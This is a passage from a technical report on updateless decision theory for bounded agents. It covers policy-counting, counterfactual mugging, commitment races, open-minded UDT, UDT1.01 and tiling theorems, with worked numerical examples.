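3. It must therefore choose from a limited set of policies, using beliefs it has had little time to improve.
4. Whatever it failed to foresee cannot enter the policy unless a later self decides what to do about it.
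5. Leaving the decision to a later self gives up some of what the agent would have gained from predictors by committing.

If all five hold, the more a bounded agent commits to, the less it can use what it learns. For instance, Soto points out that in the mugging on a distant digit of π, the digit, or the mathematics the agent would learn by calculating it, may be useful in many other situations, and the agent can't list them all beforehand.

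### Counting the policies

The number behind the second premise comes from drawing a policy as a tree. The agent acts, sees one of its possible observations, acts again, and so on. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, to shorten a long title, is one of several works on planning for teams that count these trees. In full, *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) gives the number of decision points for one agent as

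(Oʰ − 1)/(O − 1),

where O is the number of possible observations and h is the number of steps. With A actions available each time, the number of deterministic policies is A raised to that power. For two actions and two observations, the totals are:

| Steps | Decision points | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2¹⁰²³, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

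A computer that checked a billion billion policies per second would need about 9 × 10²⁸⁹ seconds for the last row. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) has the same formula for a team, with the number of agents as an extra factor in the exponent.

The figure of 1,023 counts only sequences of observations. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) also includes the agent's past actions in each history, which raises the number of decision points to 349,525. Most of the extra policies this creates differ only in what the agent would do after an action it never takes, so an agent that carries out its policy without mistakes can ignore these differences.

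The agent can't ignore the results of its own computations, which the first premise also covers. If it reads one computed bit along with each observation, it has four possible inputs per step, and ten steps again give 349,525 decision points, this time with real differences between them. Appel adds that no such table could be complete. To choose a table, the agent has to calculate how much various policies would earn, and the results influence its actions just as observations do. If it adds them to the table, it needs further calculations to choose the larger table.

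A huge number of policies doesn't always make the best one hard to find. If the agent has one probability distribution and nothing in the environment responds to its policy, it can plan backwards. It picks the better action at each of the 512 decision points in the last step, uses the resulting values to choose at the 256 points before them, and continues to the start. That takes 1,023 choices between two actions. The work still doubles with each extra step, so 50 steps would take about 10¹⁵ choices, but this is far less work than comparing every policy.

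This method can fail when the environment contains predictors, because the best action at one decision point may depend on what the agent would do at another. It can also fail without a predictor if the agent's credal set is not rectangular, as with the urn of red, black and yellow balls. The second premise therefore applies to worst-case agents in many ordinary problems where a Bayesian could plan step by step.

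### Adopting a rule without comparing them all

An agent can know that a policy is nearly the best without examining the others. The testing policy from the example with two arms and two laws can be stated as a rule in one sentence, but a table of its choices for every sequence of rewards over 10,000 rounds would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1 entries, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

With equal weights on the two laws, the testing policy is worth about 0.497. No policy can be worth more than 0.5, the average of the two best guarantees, so any policy the agent never considered could beat the testing policy by at most about 0.003.

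Any regret bound lets an agent assess a policy without comparing it with every other policy, because the bound compares it with a limit that holds for all of them. Kosoy and Pathak's learner meets such a bound in polynomial time for one class of laws. Appel and Kosoy also cite a polynomial-time method for learning two-player zero-sum games, with regret that grows as the square root of the time available. So although a bounded agent can't compare all policies, the limited set it can consider may contain a nearly optimal one, and the agent may be able to prove this before it starts.

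However, the proof covers only the laws the agent has thought of. Kosoy and Pathak describe how this limit can cause problems when the environment contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not itself belong to it. If both players adopt such strategies, each faces an opponent whose strategy is outside the class it assumed. This is the grain of truth problem, which remains open in general. Laws make the problem easier, since a law can be true of an opponent while describing only part of what the opponent does, but the agent still needs to have thought of a suitable law.

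Demski makes a related point about priors in *Coherent Care*. Updateless decision theory defines the best way to decide, given a decision problem and accurate probabilities for it. The problem doesn't supply those probabilities, so the agent needs its own prior, and someone has to choose which mathematical truths that prior should include. A theory that uses only the agent's current beliefs doesn't require that choice. Demski also notes that an unlucky prior can make a learning agent wrongly treat an action as catastrophic, so it avoids the action and never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake.

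A possibility can determine an updateless agent's policy even after the agent has strong evidence against it. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent whose prior gives even odds to living on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on their latest beliefs, and so to refuse counterfactual muggings. The agent lives on Earth and has plenty of evidence for this, but it still weighs its policy by its original odds, whatever it observes. If paying the mugger is worth $45 on Earth, the agent refuses whenever the lizards' reward exceeds $45. If the prior odds of Lizard World were one in a million, it would refuse if the reward exceeded about $45 million.

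A good learning program doesn't solve this, because the agent uses the same prior to decide whether to adopt the program. Demski concludes that agents need broad priors to learn, but that a broad prior will probably contain something that stops an updateless agent from learning.

A worst-case agent reacts differently to the lizards. Suppose it considers both worlds without weighting them, and the lizards give nothing to those who pay muggers. The worst case is then $0 whether the agent pays (in Lizard World) or refuses (on Earth), so it is indifferent however large the lizards' reward is. If the lizards instead fine payers one dollar, the worst case for paying is −$1 and the agent refuses, however far-fetched Lizard World is, as long as its set of worlds includes it. If the agent gives each world a weight, as the learning agents in earlier sections did, far-fetched worlds count for less,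 but its early weights then matter as much as a Bayesian's prior.

### Environments that read the whole policy

Appel attributes the slow progress on updateless decision theory to researchers asking for good behaviour in too many environments at once. If an environment can respond in any way to the agent's whole policy, then for every policy, some environment rewards exactly that policy and punishes any deviation, even in a situation that seems unimportant.

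Suppose there are N policies, and for each one there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 to an agent following that policy and 0 to any other agent. However the agent randomises, its probabilities of following the N policies add up to 1, so it follows at least one of them with probability 1/N or less. In the environment that rewards that policy, its regret is at least 1 − 1/N, which is very close to the maximum of 1 when N is 2¹⁰²³. If the game repeats, the agent can eventually find the right policy, but it can do little better than try them one by one, as with the combination lock in the section on regret bounds.

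The difficulty remains even if environments must be pseudocausal, meaning that they can't respond to choices in situations with zero probability. If fair coin tosses determine the observations, every history has some chance of occurring, so the environment can still require one exact policy.

Appel compares this to learning an unknown property of strings of bits. There are about a million strings of 20 bits. If the property can be anything, knowing which of half a million of them have it gives no information about the rest. A learner can generalise only if it assumes that the property belongs to a more limited class. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems, and Appel thinks that people discussing updateless decision theory repeatedly encountered one without noticing.

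The difficulty was easy to miss because it was hidden in the prior. Describing a single policy-reading environment with ten steps takes about a thousand probabilities for each of the 2¹⁰²³ policies. The usual definition of an updateless agent assumes that the agent has all this information at the start, with no account of where it came from. Appel therefore rejects the complaint that an agent that has to learn what kind of environment it is in would no longer be updateless, because the supposedly updateless agent already relied on the same information. Appel also predicts that if anyone finds a prior with good provable properties, it will put most of its weight on a much smaller, learnable class. Appel's own candidate is a class in which each choice affects the chance of the next observation independently of choices elsewhere.

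This diagnosis supports the trade-off less than it might seem to. In the class of all policy-reading environments, an agent that puts off every decision does as badly as one that commits to everything, because it still ends up following some policy and the environment rewards a different one. An argument against early commitment has to start with environments where learning is possible and show that committing early prevents it.

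### Information that a policy leaves room for

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updatelessness has never meant refusing to learn or fearing information. An updateless agent learns by responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. It doesn't need to stay ignorant, because it can learn a fact without abandoning its original plan. Yudkowsky allowed an exception when another agent deliberately punishes people for knowing something, but he thought the punishing agent would have to lose by doing so.

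Soto agreed with the definition and admitted that he had perhaps unfairly caricatured updateless agents as scared of learning. An updateless agent can decide in advance to make an action depend on later information if this looks beneficial according to its prior. It may also decide against this based on its prior, for instance because others could exploit the dependence. Soto asked which actions the agent should let depend on which future information, given its prior. He argued that no rule answers this for every prior, and that the agent has to decide before it has the information. It may make a mistake that it would later recognise but has committed not to correct.

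According to this reply, the agent faces a trade-off only because it usually can't foresee where a fact will help and where acting on it will do harm. Soto considers an agent that expects to need a distant digit of π only if a quiz host asks for its parity. The agent can commit to calculating the digit then, answering the question and forgetting the result. If a mugger turns up later, the agent still pays. If the agent instead knows exactly what a mugging would look like, it can commit to paying in that case and use the digit freely in all others.

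The fourth premise also seems to leave out an obvious kind of policy, "think further, then act". Such a policy covers discoveries the agent couldn't have named when it adopted the policy. The agent in the first section had no response to a green ball, but it would have had one if its policy had included this instruction.

An agent can estimate what further thought is worth without knowing what it will find. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models a bounded agent that splits a broadly described option into two ways of carrying it out, using a distinction it hadn't considered. The agent doesn't know which distinctions it will discover, but it has probabilities for how its valuation might change. The possible new valuations, weighted by those probabilities, must average out to the current one, because otherwise the agent should change its valuation now.

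For example, suppose an agent values a new option and a familiar one at 10 each. It expects that after more thought it will value the new option at either 14 or 6, with equal probability. If it thinks before choosing, it will take the new option in the first case and the familiar one in the second, for an expected value of 12. Choosing either option now has an expected value of 10, so further thought is worth 2, minus the value of the time and resources it uses.

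An agent that adopts this policy commits to a procedure and leaves the choice of action to its later self. The fourth premise allows for this, so the policy doesn't refute that premise, but it does show that an agent can have a complete policy and still respond to things it never foresaw. Whether committing to a procedure is as good as committing to an action depends on the fifth premise.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the choice by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to ignore, because the procedure for deciding would then depend on all the information, including the part the agent should have ignored. An agent that already knows it has lost the mugging can easily find a reason to take that fact into account. If the procedure doesn't depend on the information, the agent has in effect decided in advance what to ignore.

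### What it costs to decide later

Appel uses a standard inequality to explain why it is usually good to wait. Let f(x, y) be the reward when the world is in state x and the agent takes action y. Then

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)],

where E is the average over the possible states. On the left, the agent fixes one action before it knows the state. On the right, it sees the state first. It does at least as well on the right because it can match its action to the state.

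A committed agent can also achieve the value on the right by adopting a plan g that gives an action g(x) for every state x. But to find the best plan, it needs to know f well enough to work out the best response to states it may never meet. An agent that waits only has to do this for the state that occurs. A character in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes this as a reason for a bounded agent to update, since moving to new beliefs can take less computation than planning a response to every set of beliefs it might come to hold. Demski accepts this as one way to view the matter, but worries that it treats updateless decision theory as an ideal that bounded agents merely approximate. He thinks the doubtful quality of the prior is a separate reason to update.

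If the probabilities of the states don't depend on g, the agent loses nothing by waiting, so the fifth premise is false. With a predictor, the agent may lose by waiting, because the probabilities or the rewards may depend on the plan, as they do in counterfactual mugging.

Appel also asked when a logical inductor would come to expect better results from thinking longer before it acts. Of the several assumptions the answer requires, Appel most doubts that, for any action the agent could commit to now, it expects no more value from committing than it expects its later self to assign to that action if it waits. This assumption fails if the agent's later estimates will be predictably wrong. It also fails if an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes now but isn't clever enough to foresee what the agent will choose later. The agent then gains by committing early, even if its later self would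 choose the same action.

Soto's main example of such an opponent comes from the game of Chicken. Two players each decide whether to press their demands or give way, and if both press, both get their worst result. A player who waits to see the other's move and then makes its best response will give way to anyone who has committed to pressing, so opponents who know this have a reason to commit first.

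For example, suppose a player gets 10 if it presses and the other gives way, 0 if it gives way and the other presses, 5 if both give way, and −50 if both press. The opponent has already committed to pressing with probability q, and otherwise gives way. Committing to press has an expected payoff of 10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q. Waiting, and agreeing to share if the opponent has made no commitment, has an expected payoff of 5(1 − q). Committing is better only if q is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

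A player that has thought for a few seconds may have a very poor estimate of q. It may also fear that thinking about its opponent will reveal a reason to back down. If both players commit because their estimates are low, they each get −50. Soto calls this problem a commitment race, and points out that greater intelligence may not solve it, because opponents also become harder to understand as they become more intelligent.

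A worst-case player acts on the highest q it considers possible. If it has no idea what the opponent has done, it could lose 50 by committing and would lose nothing by waiting, so it waits. It commits only once it can rule out values of q above 1/11. Soto similarly observes that updating on an opponent's move resembles planning for the worst, since the player may get less but avoids a conflict. A cautious player therefore stays out of the most damaging races but gives way to any opponent who has committed first.

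Another argument for committing fully despite these drawbacks is that an agent that leaves decisions open can foresee that it will sometimes regret them, so it has a reason to change itself into one that leaves fewer open. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would want to stay as they are. He thought that one with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describe a theorem that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since proved. It shows that a UDT1.0 agent has no strict preference for changing itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every consequence of what it knows. A bounded agent is not logically omniscient, so the theorem does not show that it would want to keep all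 its early commitments.

### A promise with and without a condition

The following example is original to this report. An agent can make a promise to a partner who will respond to it immediately. The promise earns the agent 100 in world G and loses it 60 in world H. The agent believes only that the chance of G lies between 0.2 and 0.9. A signal will later reveal which world the agent is in, and the partner will accept a promise that takes effect only if the signal shows G.

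If g is the chance of G, an unconditional promise is worth 100g − 60(1 − g) = 160g − 60. The conditional promise is worth 100g, because it loses nothing in H.

| Option | Worst case, with g from 0.2 to 0.9 | Expected value for a Bayesian with g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise unconditionally | −28 | 20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Promise only if the signal shows G | 20 | 50 |

Both agents prefer the conditional promise. But suppose the agent hasn't thought of the signal, or can't yet describe it precisely enough to put it in a promise. The Bayesian then makes the unconditional promise, with an expected payoff of 20, while the worst-case agent refuses and gets 0. This lack of foresight leaves the Bayesian worse off by 30 and the worst-case agent by 20. The Bayesian is also bound by a promise that will lose 60 if the world is H, and the worst-case agent can no longer get 100 if the world is G.

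Suppose the partner will also accept a promise after the signal, but a late promise earns only 30 because the partner has already made other plans. Waiting guarantees the worst-case agent 0.2 × 30 = 6, so it waits. The Bayesian expects 15 from waiting and still makes the unconditional promise. It would prefer to wait only if a late promise earned more than 40. A worst-case agent that can't write the right condition is therefore more willing than the Bayesian to leave its decision to a later self. By waiting, it gives up most of the reward for an early promise.

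The agent could instead promise to act on whatever it later concludes about the world, without naming the signal. This is the policy of thinking further and then acting, in a form that the partner can read. Suppose its later conclusion is right with probability a in either world. The promise is worth

100ag − 60(1 − a)(1 − g).

With g at 0.2, the worst case, this is 68a − 48, which is positive only if a is above about 0.71. The Bayesian prefers this promise to the unconditional one if a is above 0.625. If the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the open-ended promise guarantees the worst-case agent 13.2 and gives the Bayesian an expected 42, so each recovers most of what it lost by failing to foresee the signal. But a worst-case agent must use the lowest a it considers possible, and an agent that has done little thinking may be unable to rule out a low one. The partner must also be willing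 to rely on a promise whose result neither side can yet predict.

A bounded agent can adopt a complete policy and go on learning, so the argument fails if it is meant to show otherwise. The policy can be a short rule that requires the agent to learn, and the agent can sometimes prove that no other policy would do much better. A narrower claim still holds when predictors or partners respond to a commitment at the time the agent makes it. The agent then has to use its early beliefs to decide which later findings the commitment may depend on. If it leaves out a condition it should have included, or leaves open a decision it should have settled, it may later learn of the mistake but can't recover the reward.

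Early ignorance usually pushes a worst-case agent towards too few commitments, and it can also weaken the agent's reason to look for better ones. If the agent thought that g could be anything from 0 to 1, even the conditional promise would guarantee nothing, because Murphy could choose world H. The promise would then tie with refusing, so the agent would have no reason to work out how to describe the signal. Considering regret gives it a reason, because refusing has a regret of 100 in world G and the unconditional promise has a regret of 60 in world H, but the conditional promise has no regret in either world.

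## Partial and revisable commitments

An agent that has to commit before it knows much can leave some choices open, or set conditions under which it will revise them. A choice the agent may revise is only partly a commitment, so each design has to specify which choices the agent will never revise and what it loses by revising the others. Soto, Demski, Appel and others have proposed such designs, mostly for agents that maximise expected utility under a single prior. The works that introduced these designs don't include worst-case versions, so the arguments below about how a credal set would change them are original to this report.

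### A slow agent that sets policy for a fast one

Soto suggests that a real agent works somewhat like a pair of agents: a small one with little computing time that recommends policies, and a large, fast one that follows them far into the future. This resembles Demski's policy selection, in which an early stage chooses a program for a later one. The small agent learns too, but much more slowly. If it concludes that paying in counterfactual mugging is right, the large agent will pay for a long time, whatever it has learned about the coin. The small agent may eventually change its mind and recommend something else.

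The division of labour is fixed, and only the small agent can change the policy. Soto thinks any problem this arrangement leaves unsolved is unsolvable in principle, because of the trade-off between learning and committing.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* formalizes a similar idea as a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to its beliefs at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Every observation therefore eventually influences the policy, though perhaps after a long delay.

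In Demski's example, a predictor tosses a coin once and then returns every week. If the coin landed tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100 each time. If it landed heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 for each week the agent would have paid on tails. The calculation is the same every week, so a fully updateless agent that pays once will pay every week. Suppose the predictor comes for 1,000 weeks, and a slow learner's policy starts to reflect the result of the toss after 100 weeks.

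| Agent | Loss on tails | Gain on heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | $100,000 | $10,000,000 | $4,950,000 |
| Updates after 100 weeks | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |
| Updates at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The slow learner gives up nine-tenths of what it could have gained according to its initial beliefs, but it limits its losses if those beliefs are wrong. If the predictor never pays anyone, the slow learner loses $10,000, while the updateless agent loses $100,000.

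Demski uses Eventual Learning to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn. He doesn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy the condition, and he leaves open whether some broad prior would lead an ordinary updateless agent to satisfy it. One commenter objected that in any single week the agent still either acts on what it knows or doesn't. Demski answered that he was mainly interested in repeated situations, where an agent can sometimes do one and sometimes the other.

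He also sketches a way to pay only sometimes, based on Garrabrant and Appel's suggestion that the branches could bargain with each other. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times. Paying every time maximises the agent's expected money. If the agent instead maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, a standard solution to bargaining problems, it pays twice and ends with either $300 or $20,500. If it maximises the smaller of the two amounts, it never pays. A worst-case agent does the same if its credal set lets Murphy choose how the coin lands, but not if it knows the coin is fair.

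It is hard to say how much the small agent should know. Soto describes a commitment as a set of facts that the agent will not act on. With three facts there are eight possible commitments, from ignoring nothing to ignoring everything. A real agent can't list all the facts it might learn, so it has to adopt a program that decides which ones to let through. The program could simply reject any message that contains a certain word, or it could run a copy of the agent's reasoning. The copy would judge better, but the agent can't easily predict its judgements, and the copy might react to information that the agent would do better to ignore.

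In a worst-case version of this design, a small agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update will never change its recommendation, because the offsets preserve its original ranking of plans. To change its policy, it has to discard the offsets and start again from a new credal set, which can bring back reversals like the one at the urn. It also has to learn at the right speed. In the mugging on a distant digit of π, it has to learn fast enough to count the earlier digits and become willing to pay, but not so fast that it soon works out the distant digit itself.

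### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

The slow agent can change its mind for any reason, whereas *open-minded updatelessness* lets an agent revise its commitments only after awareness growth, which happens when the agent conceives of a possibility that was missing from its prior. In ordinary learning, by contrast, the agent had already given the possibility some probability. For example, if a player discovers an unknown rule in the middle of a board game, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what probability the player should now give that rule.

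A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This can be unwise or even impossible, for instance if the new rule forbids the planned move. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then follows the one that is best under that prior. It always judges policies from the same starting point, but the possibilities it considers and their probabilities can change.

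The main example is a version of Chicken. Alice faces a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. It gives way if it expects her to press in reply to pressing, and presses if it expects her to give way, so Alice commits to pressing. She has not thought of a second type of player, who presses no matter what she does. Her options below use the payoffs from the earlier game of Chicken, and q is the chance that she faces this stubborn type.

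| Alice's reply to pressing | Payoff against the predictor | Payoff against the stubborn player | Expected payoff if q = 0.1 | Expected payoff if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 | −50 | 4 | −20 |
| Give way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Alice sees the other player press, which she had thought would never happen. She now thinks of the stubborn type and decides that she should have assigned it a probability of one half. She gives way, which avoids a loss of 50 if the player really is stubborn.

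But the predictor can foresee this too, and press on purpose so that Alice thinks of the stubborn type and gives way. She then gets 0, when a closed-minded player would have made the same opponent yield and received 10. If she had settled on any q below one sixth, she would have kept pressing, and the trick would have failed.

*Open-minded updatelessness* also defines a second version, which revises its policy unless doing so would let another agent exploit it. In this game the second version always presses, and loses 50 to a stubborn player. No agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy its revised prior recommends. The post favours the first version, which here means accepting that the predictor will sometimes win. That seems right if Alice trusts her revised prior, because at q = 0.5 she expects to lose 20 by pressing.

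Alice still needs a way to set q. One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. If an agent gave two possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and now gives a new one 0.5, the old ones become 0.3 and 0.2. Critics have replied that thinking of a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones, so the ratios should sometimes change. The proposal also leaves open the probability of the new possibility, which determines what Alice does.

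An open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded. Revising its commitments takes computation, the agent may not trust its future beliefs, and others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate and so respond to it more readily. All three reasons are especially strong for a bounded agent that deals with predictors.

A worst-case agent would have to revise a credal set instead of a prior, and this makes it easier to exploit. Suppose that after seeing the other player press, Alice thinks q could be anything from 0.01 to 0.3. Her worst-case expected payoff from pressing is 10 × 0.7 − 50 × 0.3 = −8, so she gives way. A Bayesian with q at 0.1 would have kept pressing. An opponent can make a worst-case agent back down just by raising a frightening possibility that the agent can't confine to a low probability.

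Adding distributions to such an agent's credal set can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it. Alice will therefore react to the possibility of a stubborn player, but the possibility of an unusually generous one will not change any of her guarantees. To benefit from the possibility of a generous player, she has to treat it as a separate law with its own weight, which she must choose much as a Bayesian must choose q.

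Lastly, the agent has to keep a record of what has happened, because the offsets it carries forward cover only the distributions it had already thought of. For each new distribution, it must use that record to calculate how likely its history was and what its plan would have earned on the branches that did not happen.

### UDT1.01 and effects that add up

Appel's UDT1.01 assumes that the agent will keep learning things it couldn't plan for, so it doesn't require a surprise. An observation is plannable if the agent can write down in advance how it will respond. Camera readings are plannable, at least in principle. The results of the calculations the agent uses to choose its policy are unplanned observations, because no table of responses could cover them all.

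To make choosing a policy manageable, Appel restricts how the environment can respond to it. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, and let π(h) be the probability that the agent takes action 1 after history h. In a locally affine environment, the probability that the next observation after history b is a 1 has the form

P\_b(π) = c\_b + Σ w\_b(h) π(h),

where the sum runs over all histories at which the agent acts, and c\_b and the weights w\_b(h) are constants. A change in the agent's behaviour at h therefore has the same effect on b whatever the agent does elsewhere, and the effects of several changes add up. Counterfactual mugging fits this form, because the chance of being paid on heads equals the chance that the agent would pay on tails. An environment that pays the agent only if it gives the same answer in two situations does not fit, since the effect of each answer depends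 on the other.

The restriction greatly reduces the information the agent needs. The description of a general policy-reading environment grows double-exponentially with the number of steps. In a locally affine environment, the agent needs only the constants and the weights, whose number grows exponentially. Appel reduces this further by having each self track how later choices affect its own expected utility, without tracing every intermediate effect.

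| Steps | Numbers that describe a general environment | Numbers that describe a locally affine environment | Numbers each self needs for its own expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 7 × 10¹⁰ | 992 | 31 |
| 10 | About 9 × 10³¹⁰ | About 1 million | 1,023 |
| 20 | More than 10³¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 trillion | About 1 million |

Even the last column doubles with every step. If the agent could group similar situations, it might need far fewer numbers, but Appel did not know a principled way to group them.

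#### A budget for influence

The absolute value of w\_b(h) is the influence of the agent's choice at h on what happens at b. If it is 0.03, switching from one action to the other at h changes the probability of the next observation at b by 3 percentage points. Appel calls the collection of these numbers for a given b the influence measure of b.

Total influence on any one history can't be greater than 1. If we start with the policy that makes a 1 least likely after b and switch every choice that would make it more likely, the probability of a 1 rises by the sum of all the influences, and a probability can't rise by more than 1.

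The agent's choices have limited total influence on its first observation, which limits how often an early commitment can control its behaviour. Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching history h. As a rough guide, Appel suggests that the agent's choice at h will mostly serve to influence the first observation if that influence is greater than μ(h), and that the choice's ordinary consequences will matter more otherwise. The expected number of times the agent acts mainly to influence the first observation is then the sum of μ(h) over the histories where influence is greater. This is less than the sum of the influences, which is at most 1, so the agent should expect to act this way less than once in its life.

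Lizard World, where the reward depends on how the agent behaves in every situation, can easily exceed this budget. Under strict local affineness, the lizards could still reward particular choices, but they couldn't control everything the agent does.

However, the limit is an average weighted by the agent's own early beliefs. Suppose the agent gave each step of its actual history only a 10 per cent chance, and that the influences of its choices along the way are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to no more than 1. After 20 steps the influence is about one in a million, but the probability of the history is 10⁻²⁰, so the agent is still deferring to its earliest self, as it has at every step. An agent with badly wrong early beliefs has the greatest need to stop deferring, and it is also likely to find itself on such a path.

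The real environment may not satisfy the budget either. An agent can describe any environment as locally affine by starting from a default policy and assuming that the effects of small changes also hold for large ones, but the budget no longer holds in this looser form, and the result may not make sense. Suppose that, in the environment that rewards matching answers, the agent by default answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time in both situations. The answers match with probability 0.82. If the agent extrapolates from small changes, it will conclude that answering "no" both times gives a match probability of −0.62, when the true figure is 1.

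#### Whose beliefs to use

UDT1.01 divides an action's effects into effects on the future, effects on the past through predictors that foresaw the action, and effects on branches that did not happen. The agent evaluates effects on the future using its present beliefs. It evaluates the other two kinds using the beliefs of its most recent earlier self that could still have committed to the action and had not yet seen what the action affects. A later self would already know the outcome and see nothing to gain, while an even earlier self would have preferred to wait for more information.

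In counterfactual mugging, the relevant self is the one just before the coin lands. It values the effect of paying on the heads branch at ½ × $100 = $50, and the cost on tails at ½ × $10 = $5. If the agent discovers after the coin lands tails that losing its $10 would cause a further loss of $1,000, the cost of paying rises to about $505 on the same scale. The agent then refuses, and it need not have foreseen this exception to do so.

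Appel also found a fourth term that was not in the original design. It corrects for how much an earlier self expects a later one to undervalue a commitment. For example, the later self may overlook the commitment's effect on an opponent that can't foresee later choices. Roughly, if the earlier self valued a promise at 100 and expected its later self to value it at only 70, the later self should add 30.

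Once the agent has combined these effects, it estimates how being slightly more likely to take each action would change overall expected utility, and takes the action with the best estimate. In Appel's Surprise Game, the agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting gives a reward of 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The agent's expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p − p², which is highest when p is 1/4. The probabilities in this game are locally affine, but the reward is not, because the value of fighting depends on how often the agent fights. The agent fights if it believes p is below 1/4 and takes the safe reward if it believes p is above 1/4, so an agent that predicts itself well should end up near 1/4. In a game where expected reward has several peaks, the same method can lead the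 agent to a low one, so the result need not be the best policy overall.

Appel reports that, given some strong assumptions, adding a little UDT1.01 to the agent's behaviour after any plannable history does at least as much good as adding a little of any other method. Readers can't easily check this because the series explaining it is unfinished. Appel, writing as Diffractor, began it in March 2024 and planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but by December 2025 the series page listed only the first five. The fifth, *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, deals with one of the obstacles. UDT1.01 needs beliefs about exponentially many situations and should be able to look up each belief separately. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders can look at any price before they bet, so the agent has to compute all the prices together, and there are far fewer prices on any given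 day than the agent needs.

#### Two locks and a burglar

Under worst-case choice, the effects of separate actions no longer add up, even in very simple environments. Suppose an agent can lock the front door in the morning and the back door in the evening, and each lock reduces its reward by 0.1. A burglar will try one of the doors, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that door is locked. A Bayesian who thinks the two doors equally likely values each lock at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, whether or not it locks the other. For a worst-case agent, locking both doors is worth 0.8, but locking only one is worth −0.1, because in the worst case the burglar tries the other. An agent that expects to leave one door unlocked therefore has no reason to lock the other, and may lock neither.

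UDT1.01 considers one choice at a time, so a worst-case version would need some way to consider several together. If the agent's expected reward is affine in its policy under each distribution in the credal set, its worst-case reward has no local maxima below the global maximum. An agent that can change all its choices at once and keeps making small improvements will then approach the best policy.

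The influence budget also needs to change. Suppose the credal set contains a million environments, each using its whole budget on a different history. Each environment stays within the limit, but to be safe in the worst case, the agent has to account for all of them, so it defers everywhere. If it gives the environments equal weights, each history has an average influence of one in a million, and the budget holds again. As with learning, the agent does better if it confines Murphy within laws and puts weights on the laws.

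### Would the agent keep its way of deciding?

An agent that can revise its commitments might also change how it makes them. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" if its earlier selves would not choose to alter them in its later selves. They prove tiling for UDT1.1 from the single assumption that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Under this assumption, a policy that includes self-modification has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it. They don't find this proof very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later self.

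Their more interesting result is about UDT1.0, which chooses its response to one observation at a time. It assumes the following:

- Each act of self-modification changes the agent's response to only one other observation, and can't set off further modifications.
- Modifying a response is worth as much as only pretending to modify it, given that the agent would respond that way anyway.
- The agent expects "whatever response I will judge best" to be worth at least as much as the best response it can name now.
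- The agent is certain that the response it judges best on its own is also the best when it considers both choices together.
- The agent is certain that it will go on choosing by the rule of UDT1.0.

The second assumption implies that a self-modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses the agent could choose. The third and fourth imply that the agent expects to do at least as well by choosing one response itself and leaving the other to its later self. The fifth is that it will leave the other response to such a self, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

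These assumptions allow the agent's knowledge to grow in some ways. The agent doesn't have to know which action its later self will take, and its observations can include memories. But it judges everything by one fixed prior, so it can't discover that the prior was poor. The third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A bounded agent doesn't know this, which is why it thinks before it moves.

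They hope to extend the theorem to agents that are uncertain about the results of their own computations. Such an agent would have to observe its entire belief state, but a description of that state is longer than any statement to which a logical inductor has yet assigned a probability. They describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat for handling statements this long, and conjecture that a theorem will follow if the agent's beliefs satisfy some further conditions. They also expect any realistic theorem about learning agents to keep some limits on self-modification, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

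A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* questions the assumption that modifying a response and choosing it later are equivalent. When a person decides whether to program an AI to take some action, that decision probably resembles other people's. If the AI makes the same decision a thousand years later, its reasoning may resemble that of other advanced AIs. The agent could therefore infer different things from the two decisions about how others will act, even though both lead to the same behaviour. Demski accepted that the assumption was a big one, but thought any theorem in favour of updatelessness would need something like it.

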